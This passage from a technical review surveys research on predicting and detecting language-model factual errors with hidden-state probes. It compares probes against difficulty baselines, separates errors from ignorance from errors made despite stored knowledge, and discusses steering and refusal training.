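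| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The hidden states predicted success better than both baselines in five of the six rows, but for the general-purpose Qwen model, problem length was a better predictor. On coding problems, the best probe reached 0.91 and the best word-based classifier 0.86, so much of the probe's performance could be matched using the text alone.

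These results are consistent with the failure on GSM8K, because Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a probe trained on one subject works on another. The difference in training data probably explains most of the gap, since Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also improved their GSM8K predictions by training on GSM8K. The written reasoning, the choice of token and the type of probe could also have contributed, but neither study varied them separately.

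Longer reasoning made GPT-OSS more accurate but made its success harder to predict. The averages are less precise than they look because one of the three sets has only 30 problems, and the model got just two of them wrong at high effort. But the same trend appeared in a separate test on nearly 3,000 competition problems, where the correlation between predicted and actual success rates fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. One likely reason is that the outcome depends more on what happens after the model has read the question.

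### Does the probe detect a gap in the model or a hard question?

A forecast can be accurate without any information about the particular model. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 10% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A detector that only sorts questions into easy and hard would have an AUROC of 0.90. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues asked whether P(IK) reflects what a model knows or just how hard a question is in general.

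The text of a question can reveal its difficulty in several ways. Seo and colleagues describe three shortcuts in common test sets:

- **Topic.** If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a probe can predict errors by recognising history questions.
- **Question type.** A question with two options is easier to get right by luck than an open one.
- **Incomplete answer keys.** A question about Daniel Bernoulli's field may list only "physics", so that a model that answers "mathematics" gets marked wrong. A probe can then learn which kinds of question produce marking errors.

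The small text encoder that did well on ParaRel also predicted the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's errors on five other datasets from the question alone, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.70. On HotpotQA, whose trivia questions combine several facts, removing the two-option questions lowered the encoder's AUROC from 0.68 to 0.55 and that of a probe on Llama's hidden states from 0.81 to 0.73.

Seo and colleagues also tested a simpler signal, the probabilities of Llama's most likely first tokens when told to answer in one word. When the test covered new topics, these probabilities predicted errors better than the probe did, scoring 0.73 against 0.70 on ParaRel and 0.76 against 0.73 on Mintaka. The hidden states contain far more information than these probabilities, but a probe trained on hidden states can also learn more shortcuts.

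Difficulty for people differs from difficulty for models. The competition problems in Lugoloobi and colleagues' study come with difficulty ratings based on the results of secondary-school students. Probes' predictions had correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with these ratings, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the models' own success rates. Still, at every effort setting, a probe trained on GPT-OSS's own results predicted the model's failures better than the human ratings did. So the probe had learned more than which problems people find hard, though it may have learned only which problems are hard for language models in general.

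### Comparing two models on the same question

One way to rule out general difficulty is to look at questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong. Kadavath and colleagues did this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different training text. The TriviaQA test set contained 650 questions that only A answered correctly and 826 that only B answered correctly.

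| | Questions only A gets right | Questions only B gets right |
|---|---|---|
| A's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model gave higher probabilities to the questions it could answer itself, by 5.5 percentage points for one model and 6.8 for the other. The forecasts therefore contain only a little information specific to the model.

They also trained each model to predict the other's success. Starting from B gave better predictions of B's success than starting from A (AUROC 0.872 versus 0.846), but the starting model made no difference when predicting A's success (0.863 both times).

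Ashuach and colleagues ran a larger version of this test. Pairs of their main models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. This overlap could explain why another model's states had predicted a model's success about as well as its own states had, so the researchers trained probes on all the questions but scored them only on those where just one of the two models was right.

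On factual questions, a model's own hidden states predicted its success better than any other model's did. This held in all twelve combinations of model and dataset when the comparison included a 32-billion-parameter model and each probe used its best layer, and nine of the differences were statistically significant. The advantage ranged from 0.005 to 0.081. It was close to zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones, as expected if the advantage comes from recalling stored facts.

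The advantage is real but hard to use, because the reported differences imply that a model's own states predicted its success on these questions with an AUROC of only about 0.53 to 0.61. The test may also exaggerate the gap. If the other model's states contain a signal of that model's own success, the signal will give the wrong prediction wherever one model succeeds and the other fails, which lowers the other model's score. This effect would still require some signal specific to a model.

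Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own states were not consistently better than other models' states for predicting its success on maths problems, even where the models disagreed. The probes of Lugoloobi and colleagues may therefore owe much of their success to features of the problems that other models' states also contain.

In another test, Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, listed after the words "This text discusses". Using hidden states for this text, probes kept between 54 and 75% of their advantage over guessing on the factual datasets. This is consistent with familiar names and topics playing a large role. But familiarity can differ between models, so the result doesn't show that the signal reflects only general difficulty.

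### Comparing two answers to the same question

Another way to hold difficulty constant is to sample several answers to one question and compare a right one with a wrong one. A probe that uses only the question gives both answers the same score, so this test requires hidden states recorded after the model starts answering.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports such a test on logic questions. In a preliminary result, a 2.6-billion-parameter model's hidden states for the prompt alone predicted little beyond the question's difficulty. The main probe used the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in answers that had not yet stated a result.

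Across 1,164 new questions, adding these hidden states to the model's token probabilities raised AUROC by 0.153. When the baseline also included six facts about the question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof, the increase was only 0.053 (95% confidence interval −0.006 to 0.109). The two increases are not strictly comparable, because the method of combining the predictors also changed. Much of what the probe predicts across questions can therefore be predicted from how difficult the questions are.

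When comparing answers to the same question, the probe still scored the right answer higher than the wrong one in 74% of 73 pairs (confidence interval 64 to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. Question difficulty can't explain this, because it is the same for both answers in a pair.

However, the signal was also visible in the text. A simple classifier using the words of the same 48 tokens chose correctly in 75% of the pairs. The main clue seems to be how early the result appears. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the result usually appeared sooner in the wrong answer. The probe chose correctly in 76% of the pairs where this happened, but in only 52% of the rest. On GSM8K, the probe chose correctly in 53% of 253 pairs, which is compatible with chance.

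### How much do hidden states add?

How much hidden states improve a detector depends on what other information the detector can use. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* uses a baseline that combines the prompt, the answer, its length and format, the token probabilities and the agreement among repeated samples. The hidden states come from the answer rather than the question, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

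On the task of recalling cybersecurity identifiers, hidden states alone reached an AUROC of 0.944 for Qwen and 0.915 for Llama. Adding them to the baseline raised its AUROC by less than 0.005, because they duplicated information it already had. A better way of reading Qwen's hidden states raised their AUROC alone to 0.978, but the gain from adding them to the baseline rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

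The larger gains on multiple-choice questions depended on what the baseline included. Llama often explained its choice, and when the researchers added the whole explanation to the baseline, the gain from hidden states fell from 0.060 to 0.039. For both models, leaving the token probabilities and repeated samples out of the baseline increased the gain but made the combined detector worse. A large gain can therefore simply reflect a weak baseline, which is also why the visible-answer baseline of Villuri and colleagues matters.

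These figures don't carry over directly to forecasts from the question alone, because no answer text or samples exist yet to serve as a baseline. The appropriate baseline is a forecast from the question's text, preferably made by another capable language model. Ashuach and colleagues came closest to that comparison, and on complete test sets they found almost no gain from using the model's own states.

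### When an accurate forecast is not self-knowledge

A forecast counts as self-knowledge only if it depends on what the particular model has stored. If the model learned the missing fact, the forecast should change even though the question stayed the same. A forecast can be accurate without this dependence, because different models largely lack the same facts.

For a warning system, the distinction between self-knowledge and general difficulty starts to matter when the topics or the model change. With new topics, a link between topic and difficulty may no longer hold. If a company trains a model on the company's documents, a detector based on general difficulty will keep flagging questions that the model can now answer. Gottesman and Geva's probe passed a test of this kind, since its scores rose for subjects on which the model had received more training.

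Choosing between models sometimes requires self-knowledge too. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each maths problem to one of five model settings. On one benchmark, they matched the strongest setting's 92% accuracy at about 70% lower cost. Much of that saving could come from judging general difficulty alone and sending easy problems to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models. Choosing between two equally strong models is harder because it depends on which one has stored the particular fact. On such questions, Ashuach and colleagues' probes did only slightly better than chance.

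The distinction matters most when developers use such forecasts to train a model to decline questions it cannot answer. If the forecast reflects only general difficulty, the model will learn to decline obscure questions it could have answered, and it will keep answering questions that look easy but concern facts it has not stored.

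## Errors from ignorance compared with errors despite knowledge

Most of the probes described so far were trained on labels that marked each answer only as right or wrong, regardless of what caused the error. Such a probe might rely on a conflict between the model's stored knowledge and its output, and so miss errors from ignorance. Checking this requires first separating errors from ignorance from errors despite knowledge.

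In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated errors made from ignorance from errors made despite knowledge in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. They used about 24,000 questions from TriviaQA and 23,000 from Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into Google.

### Sorting the questions

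The first step tests whether the model has stored the answer. The prompt shows three other questions with their right answers, followed by the question itself. The model answers once by always taking the most likely token and five times by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. If all six answers contain the reference answer, the question counts as known. If none does, the model's answer counts as an ignorance error. Simhi and colleagues left out questions where only one to five of the answers contained it.

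In the second step, the researchers tried to make the model fail on known questions by replacing the three right answers in the prompt with wrong ones, such as 1939 for the year World War II ended. They call this setting snowballing because earlier mistakes in a text make further mistakes more likely. If the model now answers a known question wrongly, the error counts as one made despite knowledge.

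When asked who Solomon's mother was in the Old Testament, Gemma correctly answered "Bathsheba" under the ordinary prompt but answered "Mary" after three wrong examples. The table compares this case with two other questions put to Gemma.

| Question | Reference answer | Ordinary prompt | After three wrong examples | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomon's mother | Bathsheba | Bathsheba | Mary | Error despite knowledge |
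| Manchester United's longest-serving captain | Bryan Robson | Roy Keane | Roy Keane | Ignorance error |
| The contaminated food that causes ciguatera | Fish | Fish | Fish | Right |

The study also used milder prompts. One tells a story about two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a test, and includes deliberate spelling mistakes. Others imitate different kinds of user, such as a nervous one, or tell the model to be accurate. The models got 4 to 24% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model, dataset and prompt. Even when told to be accurate, they got 4 to 12% wrong.

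Ignorance errors were far more numerous than errors despite knowledge. They made up 73 to 96% of all errors in the counts for snowballing and for the accuracy instructions, excluding the questions in the middle.

### Can a probe tell the two kinds apart?

Simhi and colleagues took up to 1,000 examples each of right answers, ignorance errors and errors despite knowledge. They saved the hidden state at the last token of each answer and trained a linear classifier to sort the examples into the three groups. In the first version of the paper, the classifier's accuracy was 60 to 70% with the snowballing prompt and lower with the Alice and Bob story, compared with 33% for guessing. In a revised version from February 2025, they added the other mild prompts, for which accuracy was about 50%, and described the separation as moderate. When the classifier only had to separate the two kinds of error,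 its best accuracy was close to 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A classifier could reach 67% accuracy on the three groups without being able to tell two of them apart. If it recognised every ignorance error but could only guess between right answers and errors despite knowledge, it would sort all of the first group and half of each of the others correctly, which is (1 + ½ + ½)/3, or 67%. The first version of the paper rules this out for the snowballing prompt, because accuracy at a middle layer was at least 70% for every pair of groups. The hidden states therefore separate ignorance errors from right answers and from errors despite knowledge, though far from perfectly.

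It is less clear what the classifier detects. Right answers and errors despite knowledge both come from questions whose answers the model knows, while ignorance errors come from other questions, which are probably more obscure. A classifier could learn to recognise obscure topics, as the text encoder tested by Seo and colleagues seems to have done. It could also pick up clues from the answer, which the model has already written. A text-only baseline on the same examples would show how much these clues contribute.

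Simhi and colleagues also trained probes on the question alone, before the model had answered, and these did better than chance. But the task was only to separate errors despite knowledge from right answers, so the results provide no evidence about whether errors from ignorance can be predicted in advance.

### Do corrections work better when the answer is stored?

If the labels are right, errors despite knowledge should be easier to correct than errors from ignorance. The researchers added an instruction to give factual and precise answers regardless of any problems in the text. It corrected 9 to 51% of the errors despite knowledge, but at most 3.2% of the errors from ignorance. A reworded instruction corrected 8 to 26% and at most 3.4%, so the gap remained, although the highest correction rate for errors despite knowledge fell by about half.

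Some of this gap follows from how the researchers chose the examples. In an error despite knowledge, the model had answered the question correctly six times under one prompt and then missed it under another, so changing the prompt again has a good chance of bringing back the right answer. In an ignorance error, the model had already failed the question six times. The result confirms that the labels are fairly stable, but it adds little evidence that the model has not stored the answers to the second group of questions.

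In the worst case, about 92% of the errors despite knowledge stayed wrong after attempted correction, even though the model had just shown that it could give the right answer. A failed correction is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't stored the answer.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, a follow-up with the same three models, used steering as a second check on the labels. They averaged the activations for right answers (F) and for wrong answers (H), then added a multiple of the difference while the model was answering:

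E′ = E + α(F − H)

Here E is the original activation and α sets the strength. The researchers applied this steering to the 48 attention heads whose activations best separated right answers from wrong ones. The added vector is the same for every question, so it can't supply a missing fact. They therefore expected steering to help only when the model has stored the answer.

Steering corrected up to 22% of the errors made despite knowledge, compared with less than 8% of the errors from ignorance. The table gives the results for TriviaQA, with ranges over four types of prompt.

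| Model | Ignorance errors corrected | Errors despite knowledge corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.7–6.6% | 18.1–21.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.7–7.5% | 13.4–16.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.2–7.4% | 13.6–18.5% |

The difference supports the labels, but many of them could still be wrong. If steering brings out stored answers equally often in both groups and never produces a right answer by luck, the ratio of the two rates is the share of errors labeled as ignorance for which the model had stored the answer. That share is 22% (4.68/21.21) for Gemma with the most natural prompts and 56% (7.48/13.44) for Llama with the Alice and Bob story.

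Neither assumption is safe. Steering may change one guess into another that happens to be right, which would make these estimates too high. It may also work less well on answers the model has trouble recalling, which would make them too low. Simhi and colleagues also calculated a separate vector for each kind of error, so the two groups were not steered in the same way. Each test used at most 200 examples of each kind, so a rate of 5% represents at most about ten questions.

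### The missing middle and the artificial prompts

Leaving out questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time removed little of the data. In *HACK*, 3 to 5% of questions had between one and five right answers out of six, while 29 to 64% had none. If many of the never-correct questions had a moderate chance of a right answer, the group with one to five right answers should be larger.

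However, the low temperature helps keep it small. A temperature of 0.5 squares the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens, so an answer that is normally ten times less likely than another becomes a hundred times less likely. The right answer can therefore be the model's second most likely answer and still not appear in five samples. For any single question, five wrong samples are compatible with a success rate of up to about 45% at the usual 5% significance level. The thousand-sample tests in *Inside-Out* also found signs of stored answers that never appeared in any sample.

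Simhi and colleagues tested how much their settings affected the labels by relabelling 1,000 TriviaQA questions with higher temperatures, more samples, longer answers and different examples. On average, two settings gave the same label for 92 to 94% of the questions. Agreement fell to about 80% when the prompt contained no examples. Exact matching also introduces some error. For *HACK*, the researchers checked by hand forty answers that had been marked wrong and found that one was essentially right.

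The prompts are a more serious limitation for errors despite knowledge, because few users begin a question with three wrong answers. *HACK* therefore used more natural prompts, including requests for help modelled on real conversations, and had people rate how neutral they seemed. With ten of these prompts, the models still failed on 4 to 11% of the questions whose answers they knew. These prompts, like the other mild ones, contained one example instead of the three used to test knowledge, so some of the errors may come from having fewer examples and not from the added wording.

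The errors also depended heavily on the model and the prompt. Simhi and colleagues found that the sets of questions two models knew had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.64 on Natural Questions. Among questions that both models knew, their errors overlapped by only 0.09 to 0.16. Even within a single model, errors under different types of prompt overlapped by 0.29 to 0.47.

This suggests that errors from ignorance are easier to predict from a question than errors despite knowledge. Whether a model has stored an answer doesn't depend on how the user phrases the request, and different models mostly lack the same facts. But a small change in the prompt may cause or remove an error despite knowledge.

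Errors despite knowledge may still have something in common inside the model. Probes trained to detect them under one type of prompt also worked on the other types. For Llama on TriviaQA, performance usually dropped by less than 5 percentage points. But these probes used hidden states from the end of the answer, so they detected errors the model had already made.

### Confident answers without knowledge

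A model can be confident or unsure whether or not it has stored the answer. *HACK* therefore divides errors into four types.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stored | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Answer not stored | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Uninformed guesses are the hardest case for a detector that relies on signs of uncertainty. A model might make one because it learned something false or because one plausible answer stands out from the rest. If Gemma gives "Roy Keane" a high probability, neither its output probabilities nor repeated sampling will reveal the mistake.

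Simhi and colleagues measured certainty only for errors despite knowledge, so they don't report how common uninformed guesses are. They measured it by the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the next most likely one, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 9% and 43% of these errors had certainty above the cut-off. Low certainty is therefore an unreliable sign of error even when the model has stored the right answer.

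They also tested methods that make a model abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Methods based on certainty did well on errors in general but much worse on confident errors, while a linear probe on the hidden states lost little accuracy. This suggests that hidden states can reveal errors that the output probabilities don't. Finding out whether the same holds for uninformed guesses requires evidence from errors where the model hasn't stored the right answer.

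### Are ignorance errors harder to detect?

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The methods detected errors linked to missing knowledge somewhat less often than other errors. This seems to contradict the idea that errors linked to missing knowledge are easier to predict, but the paper's definitions differ from those of Simhi and colleagues.

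Kim and colleagues asked each question in up to 30 different wordings, with several instructions and five sampling settings. They sorted the questions that a model first got wrong into three groups:

- **semantic illusion**, if the model gave the right answer under at least one of these conditions;
- **expressed uncertainty**, if it never gave the right answer but admitted doubt at least once;
- **confabulation**, if it never gave the right answer and never admitted doubt.

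The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

A confabulation resembles an ignorance error. Kim and colleagues treat the number of confabulations as an upper limit on how often knowledge is inaccessible, since another wording might still elicit the right answer. But a semantic illusion is often quite unlike an error despite knowledge. On the median semantic-illusion question, Gemma was right for 17% of the wordings and Llama for 13%. A model with a 15% chance of being right on each of six independent tries will miss all six 38% of the time and almost never get all six right. Simhi and colleagues would have excluded most such questions or labelled them as ignorance.

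A lucky guess can also cause a question to be classified as a semantic illusion, because thirty wordings, three instructions and five sampling settings give a model 450 chances to guess right. Some of these questions therefore probably concern facts that the model has not stored.

The comparison is therefore mostly between questions that a model never gets right and questions that it rarely gets right. The detection rate across all the methods was 6% lower for confabulations. The result for the seven uncertainty-based methods depended on whether one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know".

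| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, no invitation | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Missed by the methods | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Share of errors, with invitation | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Missed by the methods | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

The seven methods missed the two main kinds of error about equally often when the model was not invited to express doubt. When it was invited, most of the confabulations moved to the group with expressed uncertainty. The model had not admitted doubt in the few that remained, even when invited to, so it is unsurprising that methods looking for doubt missed half of them. Results also varied widely across methods, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points. These figures count only missed errors, and a method can miss fewer errors by flagging more answers, including right ones.

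The type of signal mattered more for this question. Methods that examine how the model words its answer were the worst at detecting confabulations. The four methods that use internal states detected confabulations more often than semantic illusions, regardless of how many wordings the researchers used to assign the labels. This fits the evidence from probes that missing knowledge leaves a trace in the hidden states, even when the text shows no doubt. However, there are only four of these methods, and two of them also use other signals.

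Correcting an error, unlike detecting one, requires a source for the right answer. When the model was not invited to admit doubt, the uncertainty-based methods corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied external information corrected about 20% of the confabulations.

### How many errors come from complete ignorance?

In the three models that Simhi and colleagues studied, most errors were on questions that the model never answered correctly. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite when they tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2.

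Each of their 2,925 questions names two candidates and describes a scientist in a way that fits both except for one decisive fact. For example, the decisive fact might be that the physicist did not formulate the theory of special relativity, which rules out Albert Einstein and leaves Enrico Fermi. A separate question for each candidate tests whether the model knows how the decisive fact applies to them.

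The models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5 to 37.2% of cases, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. They got both separate questions wrong in at most 5.5% of these errors, and both right in 36 to 80%. When Hu and colleagues put the two scientists' profiles in the prompt, the error rate fell to 3.4% or less for every model.

Complete ignorance is a strict criterion, however, because one missing fact may be enough to cause a wrong choice. In 20 to 64% of the errors, the model got at least one of the two separate questions wrong. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning chose the wrong scientist in 37.2% of the cases where it had missed at least one fact, but in only 6.3% of those where it knew both.

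The test also gives models few chances to err from ignorance. Hu and colleagues designed it to study how models misuse facts they have, and chose scientists with Wikipedia pages. They explicitly excluded invented answers to open-ended questions. The 5.5% is therefore not a general estimate of the share of errors that come from missing knowledge. It does agree with Calderon and colleagues, who found that the strongest models have stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts they were tested on and more often fail to recall a fact than lack it.

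Hu and colleagues also tested three detectors that use internal states on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to these questions. The detectors' AUROCs were 0.57 to 0.66 on the full set and 0.57 to 0.73 on the questions where the model knew both facts. They were poor at recognising most errors the model made despite knowing both facts, even though a conflict between stored facts and the output should give a detector more to find than ignorance does.

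## Wrong answers produced by the same route as right ones

One explanation for such poor scores is that a model can reach a wrong answer by the same internal steps as a right one. Cheang and colleagues (Association for Computational Linguistics, July 2026) make the strongest case for this. Their example is the answer "Chicago", which they treat as right for where Barack Obama studied and wrong for where he was born. (Obama taught in Chicago but studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, so a prompt about where he worked would be a better example.) In both cases, Obama's name triggers a strong association with Chicago, and the model outputs it. If the hidden states reflect only that recall, a probe can't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

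Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned about the subject, not whether the output is true.

### Sorting errors by how much they depend on the subject

The experiments used LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with prompts about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". The researchers chose these relations because the wording gives few clues to the answer. They ran each prompt twice, the second time blocking the rest of the prompt from attending to the person's name, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed.

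Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P holds the probabilities from the normal run, Q those from the blocked run, and M is the average of the two, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x)/M(x))

where each sum runs over all possible next tokens. The result is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if the two runs have no possible token in common.

In an invented example with only three possible cities, the blocked run is the same for both people because the name no longer has any effect.

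| "… was born in the city of" | Chicago | Portland | London | JS divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama, normal run | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.278 |
| Brenda Johnston, normal run | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.009 |
| Either name, blocked run | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | |

"Chicago" depends heavily on Obama's name, whereas "Portland" is close to what the model would have answered for anyone.

Cheang and colleagues set the cut-off at the average divergence over all correct answers, assuming that correct answers depend on the subject. They classed wrong answers above the cut-off as associated errors and the rest as unassociated errors. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors, so 16% of its errors were associated.

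### How the groups differ inside the model

In the early layers, the hidden states at the subject's tokens were shorter vectors for unassociated errors than for associated ones. Cheang and colleagues traced this to the MLP layers. They measured the share of an MLP's input that lay along the directions to which its weights respond most strongly, and found it was lower for unassociated errors than for associated errors or correct answers. Kang and colleagues had observed a similar mismatch between unfamiliar inputs and a network's weights, mostly in image models, and this result gives some direct evidence that it also occurs in language models.

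Less information also flowed from the subject to the last token in unassociated errors. As a result, the last token's hidden states stayed similar from one person to the next, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 at layer 25 of 32 in LLaMA. For correct answers and associated errors, the similarity fell to about 0.2 because each name moved the hidden state in a different direction. The output probabilities concentrated on one answer when the subject had a strong influence and spread over many plausible names when it did not.

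Associated errors were also more common for popular people. Users presumably ask about famous people more often than obscure ones, so a dataset full of obscure names will understate how often associated errors occur in practice.

### Detecting each kind of error

Cheang and colleagues tested how these differences affect detectors by training separate probes for each kind of error, using 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers each time. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing the errors from correct answers. The last two rows are baselines that don't use a probe.

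| Signal | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Subject's hidden state | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

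With a cut-off of 0.5, the last-token probe for LLaMA detected 87% of the unassociated errors and wrongly flagged 7.5% of the correct answers. For associated errors, it detected 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of the correct answers.

A single overall score would hide this weakness. If one probe achieved both of LLaMA's last-token scores, its AUROC over all the errors, in the proportions in which they occurred, would be

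(7,381 × 0.93 + 1,406 × 0.69) / 8,787 ≈ 0.89

One probe can't quite handle both kinds of error. Training it on a mixture lowered the AUROC for unassociated errors from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

Repeated sampling also detects associated errors less well than unassociated ones. With five samples per prompt, the consistency of LLaMA's answers separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.84, but associated errors with only 0.62. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reports that scores from several published detectors separated answers that stayed the same when the prompt changed from answers that didn't more clearly than they separated right answers from wrong ones.

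### Training a model to refuse

If unassociated errors resemble one another internally, a model trained to decline on some of them should learn to decline on others. Cheang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA on 1,000 unassociated errors, with the wrong answers replaced by refusals, and 1,000 unchanged correct answers. They then repeated the training with associated errors instead.

| Training examples with refusals | Refused: unassociated errors | Refused: associated errors | Refused: correct answers |
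|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated errors | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Associated errors | 23.5% | 33% | Not given |

Training the model to refuse unassociated errors worked well for new errors of the same kind. But the model refused associated errors no more often than questions it had previously answered correctly, so the training had not taught it to tell those two groups apart. Training directly on associated errors raised their refusal rate to only 33%. This training made one pass through the data and adjusted only a small set of added weights, so more extensive training might achieve a higher rate.

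At the rates in the first row, filtering LLaMA's original mix of answers would remove about 6,450 of the 8,787 errors and about 1,030 of the 3,506 correct answers. Of the remaining answers, 51% would be right, up from 29% before filtering. But associated errors would make up 43% of the remaining errors, compared with 16% of the original ones, so a larger share of the errors that reach users would be ones that other detectors also miss.

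### How much of the result follows from the labels?

Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors by how much the output changes when attention from the subject is blocked, so it is unsurprising that more information flows from the subject to the last token in these errors. The difference in answer probability may also follow partly from the definition. When a model gives no answer a high probability, blocking attention from the subject's name changes the output little, as the example of Brenda Johnston shows.

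Associated errors also involve more popular people, and the early MLP layers respond more strongly to those people's names. The definition requires neither result, so the labels seem to capture a real difference in what the model has learned about each person.

The cut-off could also inflate the detection scores. It is an average over correct answers, so many correct answers must fall below it, while all associated errors lie above it. Suppose half of the correct answers fall below the cut-off and associated errors are distributed like the other half. A detector that treated strong dependence on the subject as a warning sign would then score 0.75 on associated errors (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), with no information about truth. Likewise, a detector that treated weak dependence as a warning sign would score 0.75 on unassociated errors. The measured 0.93 is well above 0.75, but the measured 0.69 is below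 it. The effect is probably small, though, because the attention probe, which should benefit most from it, scored only 0.58 on associated errors.

Neither baseline uses the wording of the question. A model may get a person's father wrong more often than their date of birth, and the last token's hidden state contains information about which of the two the prompt asks for. Seo and colleagues found that a small text encoder could predict many errors from such clues.

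How much of the 0.69 reflects truth is therefore uncertain. The score is reliably above chance (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), and the probe's lead over popularity is larger for associated errors (0.21) than for unassociated ones (0.06). The probes also used only the last layer for the last-token score, while several other studies found the strongest signal in the middle of the network. So the evidence fits the word "mainly" in Cheang and colleagues' published title better than the abstract's description of standard detectors as "ineffective" on associated errors.

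### Does the answer itself contain a sign of truth?

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) present some evidence on the other side in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*. They also blocked attention, but to test what a probe depends on rather than what the model's answer depends on. They trained probes on hidden states at the answer's tokens in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, then cut off information from the question's key words.

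For some answers, the probe's prediction changed, so it had depended on how the question led to the answer. For others, the prediction stayed the same, and it hardly changed even when the researchers deleted the question and ran only the answer through the model. These stable predictions were more common for obscure subjects and for questions that the models tended to get wrong. Luo and colleagues conclude that when a model lacks the knowledge, the signal comes from patterns in its own answer.

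One method that takes this difference into account adjusts how much the answer's tokens attend to the question, depending on which kind of signal the probe is likely to use. For Llama-3-8B, it raised the detection AUROC from 0.89 to 0.94 on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, and from 0.70 to 0.79 on Natural Questions.

These results show that probes can pick up more than recall from the question, but not that the additional signal is truth. "Chicago" on its own is neither true nor false, so a probe that gives the same verdict without the question must be using something else, such as the wording of the answer or further claims in it. The answers in this study could be whole sentences, so either is possible. A text-only baseline would help to separate the two. Luo and colleagues also give no separate scores for associated errors, so their improvements may come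 mostly from errors that were already easier to detect.

A pure recall signal can still be useful. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, extended his work on Polish names to 12 models and 1,440 people and places, and he cites Cheang and colleagues' findings as agreeing with his own. In both models for which he reports the test, a probe's familiarity score helped predict errors even after he accounted for page views and the type of name, though methods that used the finished answer did better on average. A model can also recognize a name without answering correctly. In Qwen3-14B, one of the two models, the probe separated real names from invented ones, but only 16% of the model's answers were correct even for the most popular tenth of the real names.

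### Associated errors are not simply a kind of ignorance

Cheang and colleagues compared the model's most likely answer to one prompt per question with the reference answer, but did not test whether the model had stored the correct answer. Associated and unassociated errors can therefore each include errors made despite knowledge and errors made without it.

| | Right answer stored | Right answer not stored |
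|---|---|---|
| **Associated error** | "Chicago" for Obama, from a model that has stored Honolulu | "Chicago" for Obama, from a model that has not |
| **Unassociated error** | A stored answer that the name fails to bring up | "Portland" for Brenda Johnston |

Nobody knows how LLaMA's 1,406 associated errors divide between the two columns. Running one of the usual storage tests on the same prompts would give at least a rough estimate. The division probably changes with model size. Calderon and colleagues attribute more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors on Wikipedia facts to failed recall of facts it had encoded.

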